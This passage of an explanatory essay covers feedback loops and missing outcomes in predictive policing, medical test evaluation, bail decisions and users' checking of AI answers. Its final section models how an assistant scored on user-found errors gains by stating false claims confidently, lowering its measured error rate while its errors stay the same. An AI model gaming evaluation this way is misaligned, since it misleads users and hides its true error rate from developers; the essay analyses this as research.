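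PredPol's defenders object that the Oakland studies fed the algorithm the wrong data. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2025), the legal scholar Andrew Ferguson said that the early tool based on earthquake models used calls and crime reports, but not arrests. In the urn model, leaving out discovered incidents removes the loop, and the patrol share goes to 56.7% without the repair. The objection works well for burglary, which victims usually discover themselves, but less well for drug possession, where there is often no victim to call the police.

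Past patrols would not be neutral even if the reports were good. In *Smartphone Data Reveal Neighborhood-Level Racial Disparities in Police Presence*, Chen, Christensen and colleagues (2026) tracked the phones of nearly 10,000 officers in 21 large US cities. Police spent 0.36% more time in a neighbourhood for each additional percentage point of Black residents, and a disparity remained after the researchers adjusted for population density, socioeconomic status and crime-driven demand for policing. Software trained on what officers discovered starts with records shaped by such differences, whether or not its own forecasts make them worse.

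### Evidence from real patrols

Neither Oakland study observed real patrols following the forecasts. The Markup (2021), a news outlet that analysed PredPol's actual predictions, noted that Lum and Isaac had not used any. According to *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026), The Markup found that predictions were often orders of magnitude more frequent in neighbourhoods that were not predominantly white. This shows where the software sent patrols, but the pattern could come from differences in crime or reporting as well as from a feedback loop.

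A randomised trial in Los Angeles between 2011 and 2013 compared the algorithm with human analysts. Each day, officers in three police divisions received a map with 20 boxes to patrol, drawn by either the algorithm or an analyst, chosen at random. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) reported about twice as many arrests inside the boxes on the algorithm's days. But the algorithm's boxes also had more crime, and arrests per crime were about the same in two divisions and lower in the third. Total arrests in the divisions did not rise, and the racial make-up of those arrested did not differ significantly. Brantingham and Mohler had helped to develop the algorithm.

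The trial is reasonable evidence that this version did not immediately change whom officers arrested, compared with the analysts' maps. It provides little evidence about a loop that builds up over time, because algorithm days and analyst days alternated at random within the same divisions, and crimes recorded on one kind of day could influence the maps on the other. The algorithm also used reports of burglary, car theft and theft from cars rather than arrests. If arrests had been an input, their doubling inside the boxes would have raised the next forecasts there.

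Jabri's study comes closer to measuring the loop. In November 2019, the jurisdiction added two kinds of burglary to the crimes it used for forecasts, which changed the boxes that officers received. PredPol kept calculating the old boxes in the background, so Jabri could compare crime in the old boxes that officers had received with crime in similar boxes that they had not.

Serious property and violent crime fell by about three incidents per 1,000 boxes per shift, nearly 30% of the average. Calls about gunshots rose by 0.51 to 0.58 per 1,000, more than the average of 0.49. Officers may have heard shots and called them in, or residents may have been more willing to call with police nearby. PredPol used both gunshot calls and most of the serious crimes as inputs, so more gunshot calls would bring patrols back to a box, while fewer robberies would send them elsewhere. The fall in crime was about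 five times as large as the rise in calls, so if the software weighted all these records equally, a patrol would on balance have lowered the forecast for the box it visited.

Patrols can reduce crime itself, not just change how much of it gets recorded. This works against lock-in but creates a different problem, because the software may then forecast less crime in a place that is safe only while officers keep visiting it. The urn model cannot represent this because its crime rates never respond to patrols.

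PredPol's selection of boxes also changed more than the urn model would suggest. Of the 1,924 boxes it marked at least once under the original crime types over about nine months, nearly half appeared on fewer than six day shifts, and only 6% on more than 100. Lock-in could still have occurred at a larger scale, with the boxes moving around within the same few neighbourhoods. Jabri had no record of where officers went, so the estimates describe the effect of marking a box, not of a known amount of patrol time.

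Jabri also found that arrests for serious violent crime in and around the marked boxes fell for white people but not for Black people. So patrols can prevent crime and still widen racial disparities in arrests, even without feedback through the forecasts.

### The same loop in ordinary crime maps

Semsar and colleagues compared PredPol's algorithm with hot-spot mapping, the older practice of sending officers wherever recent records are densest. They simulated 300 days of policing with real crime records from Baltimore. Each officer in a neighbourhood had a 50% chance of detecting a given crime there, so three officers would detect 87.5% of the crimes. The eight scenarios varied the number of officers, the types of crime, and whether police also learned of 40% of crimes from reports.

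Under PredPol, the distribution of police relative to crime became more unequal between neighbourhoods in all eight scenarios. The same happened in six scenarios with hot-spot maps based on the past month, and in three with maps based on a longer history. A city that replaces predictive software with ordinary crime maps may therefore still have the feedback loop. PredPol detected more crime on average and was usually the fairest of the three methods over the 300 days, but its inequality grew faster, so the ranking could change over a longer period.

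The direction of the racial bias depended on the data. PredPol's patrols shifted towards Black neighbourhoods when it used records of aggravated assault, but towards white neighbourhoods in most scenarios when it used all crime records. Unlike in the urn, the shift was uneven over time, because the real pattern of crime kept changing and could draw patrols to new places. Semsar and colleagues treat the police database as if it listed every crime, which it doesn't, and assume that patrols do not deter any. Their results compare the methods on the same records, but don't establish which neighbourhoods in Baltimore really have too many police.

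### Whether police still use these tools

Almost 60 US cities used PredPol in 2015, according to Jabri. The company later renamed itself Geolitica, and the Los Angeles police, who had hosted the trial, stopped using the software. Ferguson told the National Academies workshop that many of the early programmes had ended or changed, but that forecasts were now common in everyday police systems. This makes the loop harder to study, since there may be no separate product whose predictions researchers can obtain.

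*Negotiating Risk Boundaries* lists a knife-crime model at West Midlands Police in England as a deployed example of hot-spot prediction. In September 2026, Techdirt's *predictive policing* coverage relayed a report by the news site 404 Media that US Border Patrol units analyse people's financial activity and other data to pick out drivers, whom local police then pull over. This prediction selects individuals instead of places, and police learn what a search would reveal only for the drivers they stop.

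## Medical tests and bail decisions that leave outcomes unknown

Doctors usually follow a positive medical test with a definitive examination, such as a biopsy, but seldom do so after a negative one. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the PSA blood test for prostate cancer as a typical case. Doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose PSA level is above a threshold, such as 4 nanograms per millilitre, so they learn little about how many men below it have cancer. Judging the test only by the men who had biopsies leads to an error called verification bias, because their test results determined who had one.

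### How the selection distorts a test's accuracy

Sensitivity is the share of ill people who test positive, and specificity is the share of healthy people who test negative. Suppose 1,000 people take a test with a true sensitivity of 60% and a true specificity of 90%, and 100 of them are ill. Doctors examine all 150 people who test positive and a random 10% of the 850 who test negative:

| | Ill | Healthy | Total |
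|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, examined | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| Negative, examined | 4 | 81 | 85 |
| Negative, not examined | 36 | 729 | 765 |
| All | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

A researcher who uses only the examined patients finds that 60 of 64 ill people tested positive, a sensitivity of 93.75%, and that 81 of 171 healthy people tested negative, a specificity of 47.4%. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* confirms that measured sensitivity is too high and measured specificity too low when only positive results lead to the definitive examination. The patients left out all tested negative, and they include 36 of the test's 40 false negatives and 729 of its 810 correct negatives. If doctors examined nobody with a negative result, the measured sensitivity would be 100% and the specificity 0%, regardless of how accurate the test was.

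*Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review by Greenes and Begg, which found that 26% of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980 had verification bias that their authors had not recognised. Another review found verification bias in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

### The Begg and Greenes correction

Begg and Greenes published a simple correction in 1983. It relies on the share of ill people among those with a given test result, which is still correct. Of the 150 people with a positive result, 60 are ill, or 40%. Of the 85 examined people with a negative result, 4 are ill, or 4.7%. Doctors chose those 85 at random from the 850 people with a negative result, so the same share should apply to all 850, which implies that 40 of them are ill.

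In general, the correction assumes that, among people with the same test result, being examined is unrelated to being ill. Bayes' rule then gives

sensitivity = P(ill | +) × P(+) / [P(ill | +) × P(+) + P(ill | −) × P(−)]

where + and − are the two test results. In the example, this is

(0.40 × 0.15)/(0.40 × 0.15 + 0.047 × 0.85) = 0.06/0.10 = 60%.

The formula for specificity has the same form, with healthy people in place of ill ones and the results swapped:

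(0.953 × 0.85)/(0.953 × 0.85 + 0.60 × 0.15) = 0.81/0.90 = 90%.

Inverse probability weighting gives the same answer. The observation probability is 1 after a positive result and 0.1 after a negative one, so the four missed cases count as 40. If doctors also consider other recorded information, the researcher does the calculation separately for each combination of features. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* extends the method to three screening tests, which have eight possible combinations of results if each is either positive or negative.

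The corrected sensitivity in the example depends heavily on the four missed cases in the random sample. It would have been 75% if the sample had contained two missed cases and 50% if it had contained six. The available corrections are inadequate when researchers find few false negatives, according to the title of the PSA paper.

A larger sample does not help if the assumption is wrong. Suppose doctors examine 85 people with negative results because of symptoms that nobody records, and 20 of them are ill. The corrected estimate is then 200 missed cases instead of 40, which gives a sensitivity of 23%. Using only the examined patients would give 75%, which is closer to the true 60%.

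### Random X-rays in a school screening programme

Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) made the assumption true by design in *Prevalence and factors associated with adolescent idiopathic scoliosis in Shanghai, China*, a study of sideways curvature of the spine. They screened 5,026 students aged 9 to 15 with a manual examination and an AI system that scans the shape of the back in three dimensions. They X-rayed all 185 students who were still positive after a second screening and confirmed scoliosis in 160. They also X-rayed 300 students chosen at random from the 4,841 with negative results and found two more cases.

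Each of the 300 therefore stood for about 16 students, and the two missed cases for about 32. The weighted estimates differ considerably from those based only on the X-rayed students:

| | X-rayed students only | Weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 98.8% | 83.2% |
| Specificity | 92.3% | 99.5% |

The specificity is fairly certain, but a standard 95% confidence interval for the number of missed cases puts the sensitivity between about 58% and 98%. The figures also measure the accuracy of the whole screening procedure, including the manual examination, rather than that of the AI system alone.

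Cao and colleagues did not apply the correction to their analysis of risk factors, which compared students with detected scoliosis to everyone else. They estimate that about 30 of the students counted as healthy had scoliosis. They report that a higher body mass index appeared to protect against scoliosis. Body fat might instead make a curve harder to see from the surface of the back, in which case the screening would have missed more cases among heavier students.

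Many evaluations of medical AI lack such a random sample. *Integration of AI-driven ultrasound and molecular testing to improve diagnosis*, a review of tests for thyroid nodules, found that verification bias was the most common bias in the studies it covered. Laboratory confirmation was generally available only for nodules that surgeons had removed. Cancer is more common among patients who had this surgery than among the patients an AI model is meant for, so a model trained and tested on the removed nodules may do worse on its intended patients.

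In breast screening, researchers can look for missed cancers later without examining every woman. According to *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, seven of 13 studies linked negative results to a cancer registry, while six reported only cancers found at screening. The review also reports that 11 of the studies followed every screen to its final outcome, which is hard to reconcile with those numbers.

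Checking negative results with a different method from positive ones can also distort estimates of a test's accuracy. In a study of lung scans for blood clots, described in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, only 57 of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans had the definitive X-ray of their blood vessels. For the other 74, the researchers relied on follow-up showing no sign of a clot. If follow-up is less likely than the X-ray to detect a clot, some clots that the scan missed are counted as correct negatives, which makes both its sensitivity and specificity look too high.

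Even when everyone is tested, some outcomes remain unknown if the reference test misses cases. *Beyond overall accuracy*, a review of AI systems that read chest X-rays for tuberculosis, describes a study of people who lived with a tuberculosis patient. A routine test of one sputum sample found only seven of the 23 cases present at the start. More than 30% of the people with a high AI score and an initially negative routine test later turned out to have tuberculosis. An evaluation based on the routine test would have counted these correct warnings as false alarms.

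### Reasons that nobody recorded

Doctors and judges often act on information that is not recorded in the data. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) deals with predictions of neurological recovery, for example in comatose patients. If doctors expect no recovery and withdraw life support, nobody learns whether the patient would have recovered. The doctors' expectation may depend on things they noticed at the bedside but did not record, so patients with the same records can have different prospects.

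Judges who set bail face a similar problem. They decide whether to release a defendant before trial partly by predicting misconduct, such as failing to appear in court or committing a new crime. They learn whether a prediction was right only if they release the defendant. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this problem in *The Selective Labels Problem*. A label is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict, and here earlier human decisions select which labels exist.

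Suppose 100 defendants look identical in the court's records. Thirty have relatives in the courtroom who promise to bring them back, and 10% of this group would commit misconduct if released. The other 70 have no such support, and 50% of them would. If the judge released all 100, 38% would commit misconduct. But if the judge releases only the 30 with relatives present, the observed rate is 10%.

The Begg and Greenes method would apply this 10% to all 100 defendants. Weighting also gives 10%, and it fails for the same reason as in the earlier hotel example, where salaries were unrecorded.

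### Contraction

Judges differ in leniency, and courts often assign cases to them more or less at random, so each judge sees a similar mix of defendants, even in traits that nobody records. Lakkaraju and colleagues use this in a method called contraction, which tests a model on the cases of a lenient judge.

Suppose judges A and B each decide 100 cases. A releases 90 people, and 18 of them commit misconduct. B releases 80, and 14 of them do.

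1. The model ranks the 90 people whom A released by their predicted risk.
2. The analyst removes the ten riskiest, as if the model had detained them, which leaves 80.
3. The analyst counts the misconduct among those 80. A released all of them, so no outcome is missing. If seven of the ten removed had committed misconduct, 11 cases remain.
4. The analyst compares this with B's record at the same release rate.

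The model's selection results in 11 cases of misconduct per 100 defendants, compared with 14 for B. The analyst did not have to guess what any detained person would have done if released. Lakkaraju and colleagues tested the method on data from health care, insurance and criminal justice.

But the 11 cases result from both A's decisions and the model's. A had already detained ten people, perhaps for reasons that were not in the model's data, and the model alone might have released some of them. Contraction also cannot test a release rate higher than that of the most lenient judge. If A releases 90%, the data cannot show what would happen if a model released 95%.

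Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, analyse the same situation using instrumental variables, a standard tool in economics. An instrument here is something that affects whether an outcome becomes known but is otherwise unrelated to it, such as the random assignment of a judge. Under a strong condition, differences between judges reveal the misconduct rate that would result from releasing everyone. With two judges, the formula is the difference in misconduct divided by the difference in releases:

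(18 − 14)/(90 − 80) = 40%

A's own record rules this out, because even if all ten people whom A detained would have committed misconduct, the total would be only 28 in 100. The formula fails because it requires the judges' differences in leniency to be unrelated to risk among defendants with the same recorded features. If judges detain the most dangerous people first, the extra people whom a lenient judge releases are riskier than average, and the formula gives their misconduct rate instead of the rate among all defendants.

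Chen and colleagues consider the condition too strong for many applications, so they also derive ranges that don't require it. A's record puts the rate between 18% and 28%, and B's puts it between 14% and 34%. Both judges see similar defendants, so the true rate must lie in both ranges. B's range contains all of A's, so it doesn't narrow the estimate here. But if B were more lenient than A towards young defendants, B's record could narrow the range for them. Chen and colleagues then train a model to perform as well as possible in the worst case that the ranges allow.

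### Bounds without a more lenient decision-maker

Even if nobody has released the kind of person a model would release, analysts can calculate the best and worst results the model could have. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, gives an example from consulting for a company that made small loans. When the AI and a loan officer disagreed, the repayment record showed who was right only if the officer had approved the loan, because refused loans had no repayment record.

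Each case of the second kind can change the comparison by two errors. If the applicant would have repaid, the officer made an error that the AI avoided, and if not, the AI would have made an error that the officer avoided. When both kinds of error count equally, the width of the range for the difference in error rates is therefore

2 × (share of cases that the human refused and the AI would accept).

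The range shrinks to one number if the AI would accept no one whom the human refused. If the AI would accept someone the human refused in 5% of cases, the range is ten percentage points wide.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) applied such bounds to a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. The trial tested the Public Safety Assessment, a set of risk scores based on age and nine facts about criminal history. A fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation to require cash bail or to release the defendant without a deposit. The judge saw the recommendation in a randomly chosen subset of hearings.

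Random assignment makes it possible to calculate exactly how much the advice changes the judge's error rate, although neither error rate is known. To see why, suppose a judge without advice releases 70 of 100 defendants, and 14 of them commit misconduct. With advice, the judge releases 72 of another 100, and 12 do. Let *G* be the unknown number of people per 100 who would behave well if released. The judge makes an error by releasing someone who commits misconduct or by refusing to release someone who would behave well:

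errors without advice = 14 + (*G* − 56) = *G* − 42

errors with advice = 12 + (*G* − 60) = *G* − 48

Random assignment makes *G* the same on average in both sets of cases, so it cancels out, and the advice prevents six errors per 100 cases. This holds only if showing a judge the recommendation affects defendants solely through the judge's decision. A judge who tells a defendant about a high score, for example, might change that person's behaviour directly.

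In the real trial, the advice did not significantly change the judge's error rate. Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if the court had always followed the recommendation. In hearings without advice, the judge required bail in 9.4% of cases where the formula favoured release, so the basic range is about 19 points wide. (D'Amour explains that combining both parts of the trial can narrow it.)

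But in another 20.7% of cases, the judge released people for whom the formula recommended bail, so their outcomes are known. If fewer than about 27% of them committed misconduct, the formula must have made more errors than the judge, even if it was right about everyone in the 9.4%. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the formula alone did significantly worse than the judge for failure to appear and new violent crime, mainly because it recommended bail for too many people who would have behaved well.

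*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) uses bounds to assess whether a different algorithm could be more accurate without treating groups less equally. Regulators may ask this question, and a similar one arises in US employment law when a hiring procedure disadvantages a protected group, because the procedure is unlawful if a less discriminatory alternative would serve the employer's legitimate interests.

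It is sometimes possible to tell which of two algorithms is more accurate even when the ranges of their possible error counts overlap. Suppose 300 of 1,000 outcomes are unknown, and a new algorithm makes 40 fewer errors than the old one on the known outcomes. Each algorithm's total number of errors could then fall anywhere in a range 300 wide, and the two ranges mostly overlap. But if both algorithms make the same decision in 290 of the unknown cases, those cases add the same number of errors to each total, and only the other ten can change the difference. The new algorithm therefore makes at least 30 fewer errors overall, whatever the missing outcomes are.

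Liu and colleagues generalise this by using the same possible values of the missing outcomes for all algorithms. When they measure accuracy by the error rate and fairness by how equally the two groups receive each decision, they can test whether any possible set of missing outcomes would make the current algorithm impossible to improve on. If none would, they can construct an alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair under every possible set. But to find the exact best trade-offs between fairness and accuracy, they must assume that outcomes are missing at random and that everyone has some chance of being observed.

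Bounds can also show which missing outcomes are most worth collecting. *Hidden Tails* (2026) studies the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases, which matters to a lender that could survive many small defaults but not a few very large ones. For a given model, the method ranks unknown outcomes by how much revealing them would reduce the uncertainty per unit of cost. The outcomes it ranks highest can be very different from those that are easiest to collect.

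### Learning from cases on which experts agree

Contraction relies on judges disagreeing, but they all agree on some cases. For example, New Hampshire can deny release to people arrested for murder. If no judge ever releases a certain kind of defendant, positivity fails, and we can't learn about such defendants by comparing judges.

De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, propose treating agreement among experts as evidence of the unobserved outcome. They train a model to predict the human decision, which is recorded for every case. Where the predicted chance of observing the outcome is below a small threshold, they fill in the outcome that the experts' decision implies. For example, they label a defendant whom nearly every judge would detain as someone who would have committed misconduct if released. They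 then train the final model on the filled-in and observed outcomes, and can use inverse probability weighting to correct for the remaining selection.

They tested this on a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, using 83,311 reports about 47,305 children. Call workers decide which reports to investigate, and the model predicts whether the authorities will remove the child from home within two years. With a threshold of 5%, filling in labels made no difference to overall performance on the real data, probably because workers were seldom that confident when they rejected a report.

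The method worked much better in a second test with partly invented data. In that test, De-Arteaga and colleagues set the outcome to "no removal" for every report that the simulated workers rejected, so the workers' rejections were always right. The test therefore shows that the method can pass on correct expert knowledge, but not that experts are correct when they agree.

Records usually contain only one expert's assessment of each case, so it is hard to tell whether experts would agree. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, estimate how strongly each expert's past decisions influence a model's prediction for a new case. They infer that experts would agree only when the prediction is confident and draws on the decisions of many experts, rather than one or two.

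Experts can also agree because they share a mistaken belief. Suppose every judge believes that homeless defendants never return to court, and so detains all of them. The method would label each one as someone who would have failed to appear, and a model trained on these labels would reproduce the judges' error. If the test data contain the same filled-in labels, a model that correctly predicts that many would return looks less accurate. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that observed data alone cannot reveal this error. They suggest comparing how the experts' consistent decisions affect different demographic groups, but say that this cannot settle whether the experts are right.

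A similar concern arises when researchers ask experts what would have happened to patients whose treatment ended, as in the study of neurological recovery. If doctors are generally too pessimistic about some kind of brain injury, those experts may be as well.

### When bail becomes a feedback loop

Selective labels create a feedback loop only when a model's advice affects whom judges release and the model is retrained on the outcomes of those releases.

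The Dane County trial shows the first of these links. Judges' decisions matched the recommendation in 75.5% of cases when they saw it and 69.9% when they did not, a difference of 5.6 points with a standard error of 2.0. The share of defendants who had to post cash bail hardly differed, at 25.6% with the recommendation and 25.2% without it. A court that monitored only this share would therefore not notice that the recommendation was changing which outcomes it could observe. But the recommendation came from a fixed formula, so those outcomes did not change later recommendations within the trial.

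If the court retrained a model on the observed outcomes, the effect would depend on whether the model underestimated or overestimated risk. A model trained on the 30 defendants whom the judge released would predict a misconduct rate of 10% for all 100 who look identical in the records. If judges trusted it and released everyone, 38 would commit misconduct, and the next round of training would correct the estimate. If the model instead overestimated the risk and judges detained everyone, there would be no new outcomes to correct it, which can produce the kind of lock-in described for policing.

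Even a decision-maker who accounts for the value of learning may choose to stop learning. Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, considers applicants who all look the same, such as borrowers with identical records. Wei proves that when future gains count for less than present ones, the lender's best policy is more lenient at first, because each early loan provides information. The policy gets stricter as evidence accumulates, and once it rejects an applicant, it never accepts another. The calculation gives rejection a value of zero because nobody observes what rejected applicants would have done, so it leaves out any harm to them. If the lender instead maximises its average return over an unlimited future, the best policy gives applicants some chance of acceptance whatever the results so far.

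## Which AI answers people choose to check

Doctors and judges, as part of their work, decide which outcomes become known. When an AI assistant answers a question, the person who asked decides whether to check the answer, often without leaving any record. The example of 1,000 claims in the first section assumed that people check half of the hedged claims and a tenth of the confident ones. Several recent studies measure how often people check and what affects whether they do.

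### How often people open the sources

Many assistants put links in their answers, and opening one is an easy way to check a claim. Published figures for how often people open these links range from 1% to 42%, mainly because they measure different things.

The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports survey results from 27 countries and territories on how often people click through to the original news source. Only 4% of all respondents said they always or often do so from chatbots, compared with 19% from search engines and 17% from social media. But only 9% of respondents used chatbots for news. According to Press Gazette, a trade publication, 42% of those users said they always or often click through, which is about 4% of all respondents. The low figure therefore mostly reflects how few people get news from chatbots, and it doesn't show that chatbot users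 click through less than people who use search engines.

Other surveys give figures between these two. In the six-country survey for the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), 33% of people who had seen AI-generated answers in their search results said they always or often click the links. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) describes a UK survey for a publishers' trade body in which one in four ChatGPT users said they click through.

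All of these findings are self-reported, but the Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* uses the browsing records of 900 US adults from March 2025. These adults clicked a link in Google's AI summary on only 1% of visits to pages that had one. If a third of people clicked at least half the time, and saw as many summaries as everyone else, the figure would be at least 16%. People therefore seem to overestimate how often they click. The studies cover different countries, and Pew counted only the first three links in each summary, but these differences probably can't explain such a large gap.

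Pew also found that people clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits with a summary and 15% of those without one. The summaries may not have caused all of this difference. Google showed them for 53% of searches with ten or more words but only 8% of those with one or two, and people may click less after long searches anyway.

Clicks are also an imperfect measure of checking. Of the chatbot users who click through to news sources, 51% told the Reuters Institute that they do so for more detail, although chatbot users were more likely than users of search or social media to click to verify something. People can also check an answer without opening any of its links, so click-through rates can be far lower than the rate at which people check. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) found in *The Decision to Verify* that a chatbot's own links made up only 1% of the ordinary web pages people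 visited while answering questions with its help.

Satisfaction ratings cannot replace checking the answers. In a user study reported in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026), participants clicked references most often in ChatGPT, at about 12%. They were mostly very satisfied with the answers, even those from systems with less accurate references.

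### The same answers in a warmer tone

Yazan and colleagues tested whether a chatbot's tone affects how much people check its answers. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions on obscure facts, such as which South American country has the most plant species after Brazil. A chatbot suggested an answer to each, and three of the six suggestions each person saw were wrong. Some participants, chosen at random, got a neutral chatbot. The others got the same answers rewritten in a warm style, with emojis and the opening "Amazing question!" Everyone could use any other source, and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

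Neither the chatbot's warm tone nor a wrong answer had a detectable effect on whether people looked elsewhere. Checking depended mostly on the person. Eighty-two participants visited ordinary web pages for all six questions, and 63 visited none. People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to look. People looked more often when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot, but this sense of difficulty led them to reject right answers as well as wrong ones.

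Weighting can work for estimating an assistant's error rate if people don't check false answers more often than true ones that look the same. This result is some evidence that they don't, but it is imprecise. It is compatible with the odds of visiting an ordinary web page being anywhere from about 40% lower to about 70% higher when the chatbot was right.

Nearly a third of participants never opened an ordinary web page, so a developer would learn little about the answers those people got. If trusting users also ask different kinds of questions, users will catch a smaller share of the errors on those questions. The sample itself may contain too many sceptics or too few, because most people who started the survey left when they learned they had to install the extension.

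Tone did affect people's final choices. With other factors held constant, the odds of agreeing with a wrong answer were about twice as high for the warm chatbot. The effect was significant only for wrong answers, as Yazan and colleagues emphasise, but the estimated effect on right answers was nearly as large and only just missed significance, so warmth may make people more agreeable in general. Either way, a user who looks up a false claim and still accepts it won't report an error, so the developer either counts the failed check as a success or never learns of it.

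Yazan and colleagues also recommend consulting a second AI tool, because people who did so were more accurate. However, the same people were no more accurate on questions where they used other AI tools more than usual, so their higher accuracy may have had another cause.

### Showing people how uncertain the model is

Stated confidence seems more likely than a friendly tone to affect whether people check an AI's answer. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) reports interviews in which several people said they would use a confidence indicator to decide whether to check further. One took high confidence to mean that the AI had already verified the answer.

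In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions, each with a prepared answer from a language model. Half the answers were wrong. One group saw no information about uncertainty. A second saw one score for the whole answer, a third saw a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, and a fourth saw uncertain words highlighted in red.

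The diagram reduced checking. People who saw it clicked the answer's links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% for those who saw no uncertainty, and searched the web on 25% instead of 34%. The other two displays had no significant effect on either measure. The highlighted words raised how often people agreed with the model from 67% to 73%. None of the displays improved the accuracy of people's final answers.

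The diagram also laid out arguments for and against the answer, and this summary may have reduced checking even without the scores. One participant said they hadn't checked because the tool had summarised all the key information.

The displays may also have helped people direct their checks towards errors. With the diagram, people searched the web on 34% of questions when the model was wrong and 16% when it was right. With a single score, they reported searching on 51% and 40%. Without uncertainty information, they did not check wrong answers significantly more than right ones, as with the warm and neutral chatbots. A developer who calculated the model's error rate only from checks made with these displays would get too high a figure, as in the first example of 1,000 claims.

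Evidence is mixed on whether plain phrases such as "I'm not sure" lead people to check an AI's answer. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) cites earlier research in which such phrases made people more likely to verify an answer. Yazan and colleagues, however, cite a 2024 experiment by Kim, Liao and others as evidence that uncertainty does not lead people to seek more information when an AI is present.

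Hedging has a clearer effect on whether people accept an answer. In an experiment in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), researchers added hedges only to the AI answers they knew were wrong. Acceptance of the wrong answers fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of the correct ones hardly changed. A real assistant doesn't know which of its answers are wrong. When the researchers placed hedges using the model's own uncertainty, some correct answers were hedged too, and people thought those were less likely to be right. Users may also reject a hedged answer without checking it, in which case they never find out whether it was true.

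### General and specific warnings

Most chatbots display a standing warning that they can make mistakes. In a survey reported in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), people rated such general statements lower than direct advice to double-check a result. These ratings don't show whether the preferred wording changes what people do. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of studies on warnings and similar cues, distinguishes between doubting an answer, verifying it, and relying on it. According to TechRepublic's *AI Chatbot Warnings May Not Stop Hallucinations, Researchers Say*, most of the studies in the review measured only reliance.

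Some warnings are specific to a task or type of case. In one experiment covered by the review, researchers told some participants what kinds of cases an AI tended to get wrong. Extra checks reduce the bias in a measured error rate only if they make the checking rates more equal, so whether a warning is general or specific can matter more than how much checking it produces. Suppose a general warning doubled all checking in the original example, to 20% of confident claims and all hedged ones. People would make 360 checks and find 68 errors, so the measured error rate would still be 18.9%. If a warning instead raised checking of confident claims alone to 50%, people would make 500 checks and find 50 errors, which gives the true rate of 10% because they would check both kinds of claim equally often.

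### When the answer looks like finished work

People may also check less when an assistant produces something that looks complete. *The AI Fluency Index* (Anthropic, 2026) analysed 9,830 conversations with the company's assistant Claude from one week in January 2026, each with several exchanges. In 12.3% of them, Claude produced an artifact, such as a document, a piece of code or an interactive tool. Users in these conversations gave more detailed instructions and were, for example, 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal. But they were 3.7 points less likely to check facts, 3.1 points less likely to question Claude's reasoning and 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context.

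The relative size of these differences depends on how common each behaviour is, which we can work out for two of them from other published figures. Users who refined their requests over several turns questioned Claude's reasoning 5.6 times as often as users who did not. Anthropic's *A discussion guide for the AI Fluency Index* gives this difference as 14.7 percentage points, so the two rates must be about 18% and 3%. Since 86% of conversations included refinement, users questioned the reasoning in about 16% of all conversations. The rate was about 13% in conversations with artifacts and 16% in the others, a relative drop of about a fifth. A similar calculation for missing context gives about 16% with artifacts and 21% without, a drop of about a quarter.

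These drops are more surprising because refinement was 9.7 points more common in conversations with artifacts. If refinement had its usual association with questioning, we would expect users to question Claude's reasoning about 1.4 points more often in those conversations, but they questioned it 3.1 points less often.

Anthropic stresses that these are correlations. A polished answer might discourage people from checking it, but people who ask for a page layout may also have fewer facts to check than people who ask about the law. Users may also test artifacts elsewhere, for example by running the code or showing a draft to a colleague. The AI model that classified the conversations could detect only behaviour visible in them.

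This last limitation is serious for measuring how carefully people work with AI, but it matters less for studying the feedback loop. If a user runs Claude's code, finds a bug and fixes it without returning to the conversation, Anthropic's record of the conversation won't include the error. Less checking within conversations could therefore distort training data even if people check artifacts as thoroughly as everything else.

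### Rewording sixty false claims

The first section's example included a new version of the assistant that stated all 200 doubtful claims confidently. Suppose instead that it rewords only the 60 false ones and leaves the other 140 hedged. People still check a tenth of confident claims and half of hedged ones, so on average they get this:

| Wording | Claims | False | Checks | False claims found |
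|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 860 | 100 | 86 | 10 |
| Hedged | 140 | 0 | 70 | 0 |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 156 | 10 |

The measured error rate falls from 18.9% to 6.4%, although the number of false claims is unchanged. When the assistant reworded all 200 doubtful claims, people also found 10 errors, but in only 100 checks, so the measured rate was 10%. Here, people make 70 checks on the 140 true claims that are still hedged and find no errors, which pushes the measured rate below the true one.

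An assistant doesn't need to know which claims are false for training to push it in this direction. Suppose a developer subtracts one point for every error that users find, and let *q* be the chance that a particular claim is false. The expected loss is

0.5 × *q* if the assistant hedges the claim, and

0.1 × *q* if it states the claim confidently.

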